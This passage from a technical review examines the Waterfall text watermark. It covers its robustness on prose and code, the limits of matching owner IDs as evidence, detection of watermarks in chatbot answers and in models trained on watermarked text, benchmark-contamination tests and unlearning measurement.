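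Gumbel-max doesn't allow this because it has no equivalent of κ. Fernandez and colleagues raised the logits of green tokens by at most 4, whereas a κ of 6 puts a difference of 12 between the peak and the trough of Waterfall's wave. It isn't yet clear whether a high κ still works with models that leave as little choice between tokens as Gemma 3 does. Copyists will also have the better models, and the results with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral show how that affects detection.

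### Program code

Code is a harder test of fidelity because a program either works or doesn't. Lau and colleagues watermarked about 800 short JavaScript problems using a 34-billion-parameter code model with κ set to 3, and had the model check and correct its own output in three rounds. Waterfall's AUROC was 0.904, falling to 0.718 after another LLM paraphrased the code. SrcMarker, a trained watermark designed for code, scored 0.726 before paraphrasing and 0.662 after. On Python, Waterfall's AUROC was 0.897.

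Waterfall measured fidelity by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes the original program's tests, and reported a score of 0.969. Fernandez and colleagues used pass@1, the chance that a single attempt works, and got much worse results. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at ordinary settings, 92% of the watermarked Python programs worked, but the watermark test detected only 3% of the working ones at a false positive rate of 0.1%. When they made the model's choices more random, detection rose to 29%, but only 71% of the programs worked. With a 70-billion-parameter model, about 90% worked and the watermark test detected almost none.

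These results conflict less than they seem to. If each attempt worked only 30% of the time, ten independent attempts would include at least one success 97% of the time, so a pass@10 of 0.969 is compatible with a paraphraser that usually breaks the code. Similarly, a detector with an AUROC of 0.904 can still have a low detection rate at 0.1% false positives. Pass@10 is a reasonable measure for an owner who has good tests and can discard the failures, but pass@1 is the relevant measure for an owner without tests.

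Broken programs can also make detection look better than it is. Fernandez and colleagues found that these programs often contain repeated passages, which raise the detection score. With the smallest Llama model at its most random setting, the test detected the watermark in 72% of all programs but only 29% of the working ones.

### How many owners can the method tell apart?

Lau and colleagues put the number of possible IDs at about 10^130274, which is the number of ways to order a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens multiplied by the 31,999 available waves. Owners will not run out of IDs, but this figure doesn't measure how many IDs a test can tell apart. At most about 10^1802 different texts of 400 tokens are possible, so nearly all of those IDs could not have a unique 400-token text.

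The Waterfall paper tested watermarked texts with the right ID and with 1,000 wrong ones, and computed an AUROC for each wrong ID. Nearly all the values were close to 0.985, and a test with 100,000 wrong IDs gave similar results. M-BIT and P-NLW did much worse with some IDs, because two of their IDs may differ in a single bit. In Waterfall, even a small difference between IDs produces unrelated shuffles.

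But each of these comparisons involves only one wrong ID. An AUROC of 0.985 means that a wrong ID outscores the right one in about 1.5% of comparisons. A service that searched 100,000 wrong IDs would find, on average, about 1,500 per text that score higher than the right one. Most of these would come from texts with a weak watermark, and a strongly marked text might have none.

Unwatermarked texts can also produce false matches, about 10,000 per text if a million IDs are tried at a false positive rate of 1%. To keep the chance of any false match below 1%, the rate for each ID would have to be one in 100 million. *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (2026) similarly adds up the false positive rates of all the hidden messages a text might contain. According to *XMark* (2026), research on watermarks that carry messages has paid little attention to the risk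 of decoding a message from a text that contains none.

In a set of 1,360 clean texts, about 14 are above a 1% threshold, but the set is too small to measure a false-positive rate of one in a million directly. *TextSeal* (2026) reports a check of a newer watermark on a million unwatermarked passages, and Fernandez and colleagues used 1.5 million documents. A Waterfall service would need a check on this scale, and probably longer texts, before it could search a large register of owners.

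### What a match proves

By the same arithmetic, a dishonest claimant can find an ID that "matches" someone else's text. At a 1% threshold, this takes about 100 random tries, or 3.5 seconds at the verification speed Lau and colleagues measured. A threshold of one in a million would extend the search only to about ten hours. A match is therefore worthless as evidence if the claimant could have chosen the ID after seeing the disputed text.

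The owner has to fix the ID beforehand, for example by depositing it with a notary or a watermarking service, or by publishing a dated hash of it. The wave, the value of *n* and the threshold should be recorded too, because a claimant who can choose them later gets more attempts at a match. Lau and colleagues describe one system where a central service assigns the IDs and another where owners generate their own. In the second system, owners need a separate record of this kind.

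If the ID was fixed in advance and the threshold is strict, a match is good evidence that the suspect text derives from a text watermarked with that ID. It doesn't show that whoever added the watermark wrote the text, since anyone can run another author's article through Waterfall. If a copyist adds a second watermark, the copy may match both IDs, and the author then needs a dated earlier version that carries only the first. A match also doesn't show that the copying was unlawful, because the other side may have a licence or may have taken the text from a third party. The absence of a match proves very little, because the test misses many paraphrased copies.

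Lu and colleagues note that verification requires the secret key, so an opponent who wants to check the result needs either the ID or a neutral expert to run the test. Anyone who learns the ID can write new texts that carry the owner's watermark, so an owner who expects several disputes would benefit from using more than one ID.

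## Detecting the watermark in a language model's output

A chatbot can answer questions from an article in its prompt without displaying the article. Lau and colleagues tested whether the article's watermark can be detected in such answers. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write three questions about each of 300 articles, then answer them with the watermarked article in its prompt. Waterfall's AUROC on the answers was 0.775, compared with 0.525 for M-BIT and 0.502 for P-NLW. The answers reuse some of the article's phrases, whose n-grams still carry the watermark signal.

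At a 1% false positive rate, the test detected 12% of single replies and 91% of sets of ten. The owner can pool replies by adding up their token counts before computing the verification score. Ten replies contain ten times as much signal, but chance variation grows only by the square root of ten, about 3.2, because random deviations partly cancel. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 12% detection rate corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations between marked and clean replies. Pooling ten replies widens the gap 3.2 times, to 3.7 standard deviations, which predicts the measured detection rate of 91%. This only works if the replies use different phrases, since repeating the same phrase adds no new evidence.

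### How training passes the watermark on

Training a language model makes each token of the training text more likely after the tokens before it. Suppose the owner ID puts "large" near the peak of the wave after the words "a very". The owner's articles then contain "a very large" more often than they otherwise would, and a model trained on them becomes slightly more likely to write it. The owner's test can detect this bias in the model's output. The model may also memorise whole passages and reproduce the watermark along with them.

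Lau and colleagues tested this with abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. They treated each subject category as a separate owner with its own ID and watermarked 4,000 abstracts per owner. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, on the watermarked abstracts of 1, 5, 10, 20 or 100 owners. They made five passes through the data using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices without changing the model's original weights. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on the same abstracts without watermarks.

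To test for an owner's watermark, the researchers prompted the fine-tuned model with the first 50 tokens of a random training abstract, had it generate 100 more, and scored only the new tokens. The AUROC reached 1.0 after about 100 queries, or 10,000 tokens of output. This held even with 100 owners, when each owner's abstracts made up 1% of the fine-tuning data. Adding owners weakened the signal at first, but the results for 20 and 100 owners were the same.

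Llama 2 wrote the watermarked abstracts, and GPT-2 splits text into different tokens than Llama 2 does. The watermark was still detectable in GPT-2's output because the test works on text, which the owner's program can split again with the Llama tokenizer.

The watermark did little harm to the trained models. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was less than 1% higher with watermarked data on both collections tested. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Two other language tests gave erratic results. On one, MRPC, accuracy fell from about two thirds with one owner to about one third with 100, both with and without the watermark, so the fine-tuning itself probably caused the drop.

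### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The experiment resembles what a company does when it adapts a small model to a particular collection of texts. The newspapers' lawsuits mostly concern pretraining, in which a model learns from a large part of the internet. Lau and colleagues did not test pretraining, a single pass through the data, a large model, or an owner whose texts made up less than 1% of the data. A publisher with 100,000 articles of 400 tokens each has 40 million tokens. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, that is 0.0004%, or 1/2,500 of the smallest share in the experiment.

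*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) objects that Waterfall needs strong memorisation and repeated passes through the data, which limits its use for pretraining. It adds that Waterfall doesn't suit collections of very short texts, such as test questions. The objection is plausible, but the paper's experiments did not include Waterfall, so it is still unknown how quickly the watermark's signal weakens with fewer passes.

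Researchers call the trace a watermark leaves in a trained model "radioactivity". *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), which appeared a few months before Waterfall, studied this trace for a different kind of watermark, one added to a model's own output. It showed that a provider can tell with high confidence whether someone has fine-tuned another model on the provider's watermarked output. This is difficult in realistic conditions if the output has no watermark.

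Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to pretraining in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*. They wanted to detect whether a model had been trained on the questions in a benchmark, a question set that researchers use to compare models, because such training makes the model's score misleadingly high. They rewrote three benchmarks with a Llama model and a green list, then trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens. During training, they inserted the benchmarks (about 500,000 tokens in total) 4, 8 or 16 times.

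Their test feeds the watermarked questions into the model and records its top prediction for the next token after each token, so the model doesn't need to generate any text. Half of these predictions should be green by chance. The result is a p-value, the probability that a model not trained on the benchmark would predict at least as many green tokens.

| Times in training | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | MMLU sample (325,000 tokens) |
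|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.000002 |
| 8 | 0.000003 | 0.00003 | below 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² | below 10⁻¹² |

These p-values come from a tiny bias. After 16 repetitions, 53% of the predictions on ARC-Easy were green, three percentage points more than expected by chance. Over 47,000 predictions, that excess is 13 standard deviations. The evidence was weakest for the smallest benchmark, where four repetitions were not enough for reliable detection.

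A watermark can survive pretraining, at least in a small model that sees the text several times. But the test requires the model's prediction after every token, which an outsider can get only if the model is open or its developer cooperates. The test also works best when the suspect model and the paraphraser share a tokenizer, since otherwise only tokens found in both vocabularies count. A developer could try to avoid detection by rewriting the questions or training only on the answers.

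The same kind of trace appears in distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. *TextSeal* reports that its watermark carries over from a model's reasoning to a student model trained on it. This watermark leaves the probability of every token unchanged when averaged over all possible keys, but the student can still learn it because the provider generates all the text with the same two keys.

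### Comparing a published version with secret ones

Rastogi and colleagues developed a test for texts that appear only once in pretraining. It works as follows:

1. A language model paraphrases each document several times, using a green-list watermark with a different key each time.
2. The owner picks one version at random, publishes it and keeps the others secret.
3. The owner measures the suspect model's perplexity on the published version and subtracts its average perplexity on the secret versions of the same document.
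4. A paired t-test checks whether the differences are below zero on average by more than chance would explain.

A model that was not trained on the published version should not assign it a higher probability than the other versions, because all of them come from the same paraphraser and differ only in their keys. Comparing the human original with a paraphrase would not be a fair test, because language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text.

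Pairing removes differences between documents, such as some being harder to predict than others. The test divides the average difference within pairs by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of documents. Suppose the published versions of 1,000 documents have a perplexity 0.1 lower on average than their counterparts, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, so the average difference is about 3.2 standard errors below zero and the p-value is below 0.001.

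Rastogi and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on 6.7 billion tokens of web text. The text included four benchmarks of 1,000 questions each. Every question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data. The test detected all four, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007. When the team repeated the experiment with paraphrases that had no watermark, the p-values were 18 to 212 times higher, though still below 0.05. The method also detected 500 conference paper abstracts and 44 newsletter posts.

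On five models that had not seen the texts, the p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.94, so there were no false alarms. To check whether the trained model was simply biased toward text written with the public key, the researchers gave it new documents with the same key. The p-values were again above 0.05, though the lowest was 0.07.

The method found much smaller traces than Lau and colleagues looked for, but it needs the probability the model assigns to each token of a given text. Many commercial services don't provide these probabilities, whereas Waterfall needs only the model's output. An owner could prepare for both tests by making several Waterfall paraphrases with different IDs, publishing one and keeping the rest secret. Nobody seems to have tried this combination, although the paired test doesn't depend on a green list. It would multiply the amount of paraphrasing, and Rastogi and colleagues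 found that detection improved as the number of secret versions increased to about five.

### What would count as evidence

An AUROC of 1.0 shows that Lau and colleagues could separate the outputs of models trained on watermarked abstracts from those of models trained on the originals. A publisher that suspects a company of training on its articles has no such comparison model. It needs a p-value, the probability that a model not trained on its articles would score as high.

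Lau and colleagues don't compute p-values, but the verification score *q* allows it. In text without the owner's watermark, every position in the permuted vocabulary is equally likely. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the text has N independent ones, *q* then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√(VN). The number of standard deviations above chance is therefore

z = q√(VN)

With 10,000 tokens of output, a p-value of one in a million requires a z-score of about 4.8. To reach that score, the tokens need an average height of only 0.034 on a cosine wave that peaks at 1. This is why 100 queries can reveal a bias too small to see in a single reply.

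The formula is valid only if the tokens are independent, so it is distorted by repeated phrases and by a key that happens to favour common phrases. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a key for which 50.5% of the tokens in ordinary text are green instead of 50%. The difference is invisible in 100 tokens, but in 100,000 it amounts to about three standard deviations, which would give a model that never saw the watermark a p-value below 0.001. Pooling increases this error along with the signal.

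A text owner using Waterfall could guard against both problems by testing the same output with many other random IDs. Repeated phrases and common n-grams affect those IDs' scores too, so the scores show how high an ID can score by chance on that output. If the owner chose the real ID at random before publication and it outscores 100,000 others, the p-value is about one in 100,000. At the speed Lau and colleagues measured, testing that many IDs on 10,000 tokens would take about a day on one 16-core processor.

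Random IDs don't help if the watermark is already in the prompt. A model can copy marked phrases from a prompt without having trained on them, as the question-answering test shows. Lau and colleagues scored only newly written tokens, but these may repeat phrases from the prompt. They also seem to have prompted each model with abstracts from its own training data, so only the models trained on watermarked text received watermarked prompts. Some of the measured signal may therefore come from copying rather than training, and the paper has no figures that separate the two effects. An owner can avoid the problem by ignoring every n-gram that appears in the prompt, or by using prompts without a watermark.

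Fernandez and colleagues describe another way a model can be wrongly accused. WaterMax, one of the watermarks they tested, generates several ordinary continuations of a few tokens each and keeps the one with the most green tokens, without changing the logits. The resulting text is made of words a language model would naturally choose, but unusually many of them are green. A model that has never seen the text but writes in a similar way will predict many of the same words, and so appears to have learned the watermark.

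The prediction test used about 100,000 tokens from each of three watermarking methods and a model that had never trained on them. The p-value was 0.93 for an ordinary green list and 0.76 for a green list with beam search, so neither gave a false positive. WaterMax did, with a p-value of one in a million.

Lau and colleagues suggest an optional step for owners who use beam search, which is to pick the final text from several finished versions by balancing fidelity against watermark strength. Choosing partly by the watermark creates the same kind of bias as WaterMax. The bias is probably much weaker here, because the owner chooses once per article instead of every few tokens. But it is in the same direction for every article, so it would add up over a large collection. The main experiments did not use this step. Owners who plan to feed their articles into a suspect model and test its predictions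 should choose the final version by fidelity alone.

Even a sound p-value doesn't show how the watermark reached the model. Watermarks can pass through distillation, so the developer may have trained on the output of another model that had learned from the articles, without using the articles directly.

### Later uses on models

Lau and colleagues mention, only as a possibility, that training on watermarked text could also help to mark open models. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't make users run the code that adds an ordinary model watermark. If the model had learned the watermark from its training data, its output would carry the signal without that code.

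The group's later project, WaterDrum, uses an adapted version of Waterfall to measure unlearning, which is the removal of particular texts' influence from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. This may be needed, for example, when an owner withdraws permission to use their texts. Each owner watermarks their texts with a separate ID before training. After unlearning, the model's output is checked for the ID of the owner whose texts were to be unlearned, and the verification score indicates how much influence those texts still have.

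Many other measures of unlearning need a reference model retrained without the texts, and unlearning is supposed to avoid that retraining. Lu and colleagues compared several measures against their own list of requirements, and only WaterDrum met all of them. WaterDrum can't be applied to models that have already trained on unmarked text.

A developer has a reason to lower the score without removing the texts' influence, and an owner has a reason to report a score that is too high. Lu and colleagues therefore require a robust watermark, keys that only the data owners know, and a trusted third party to check the scores.
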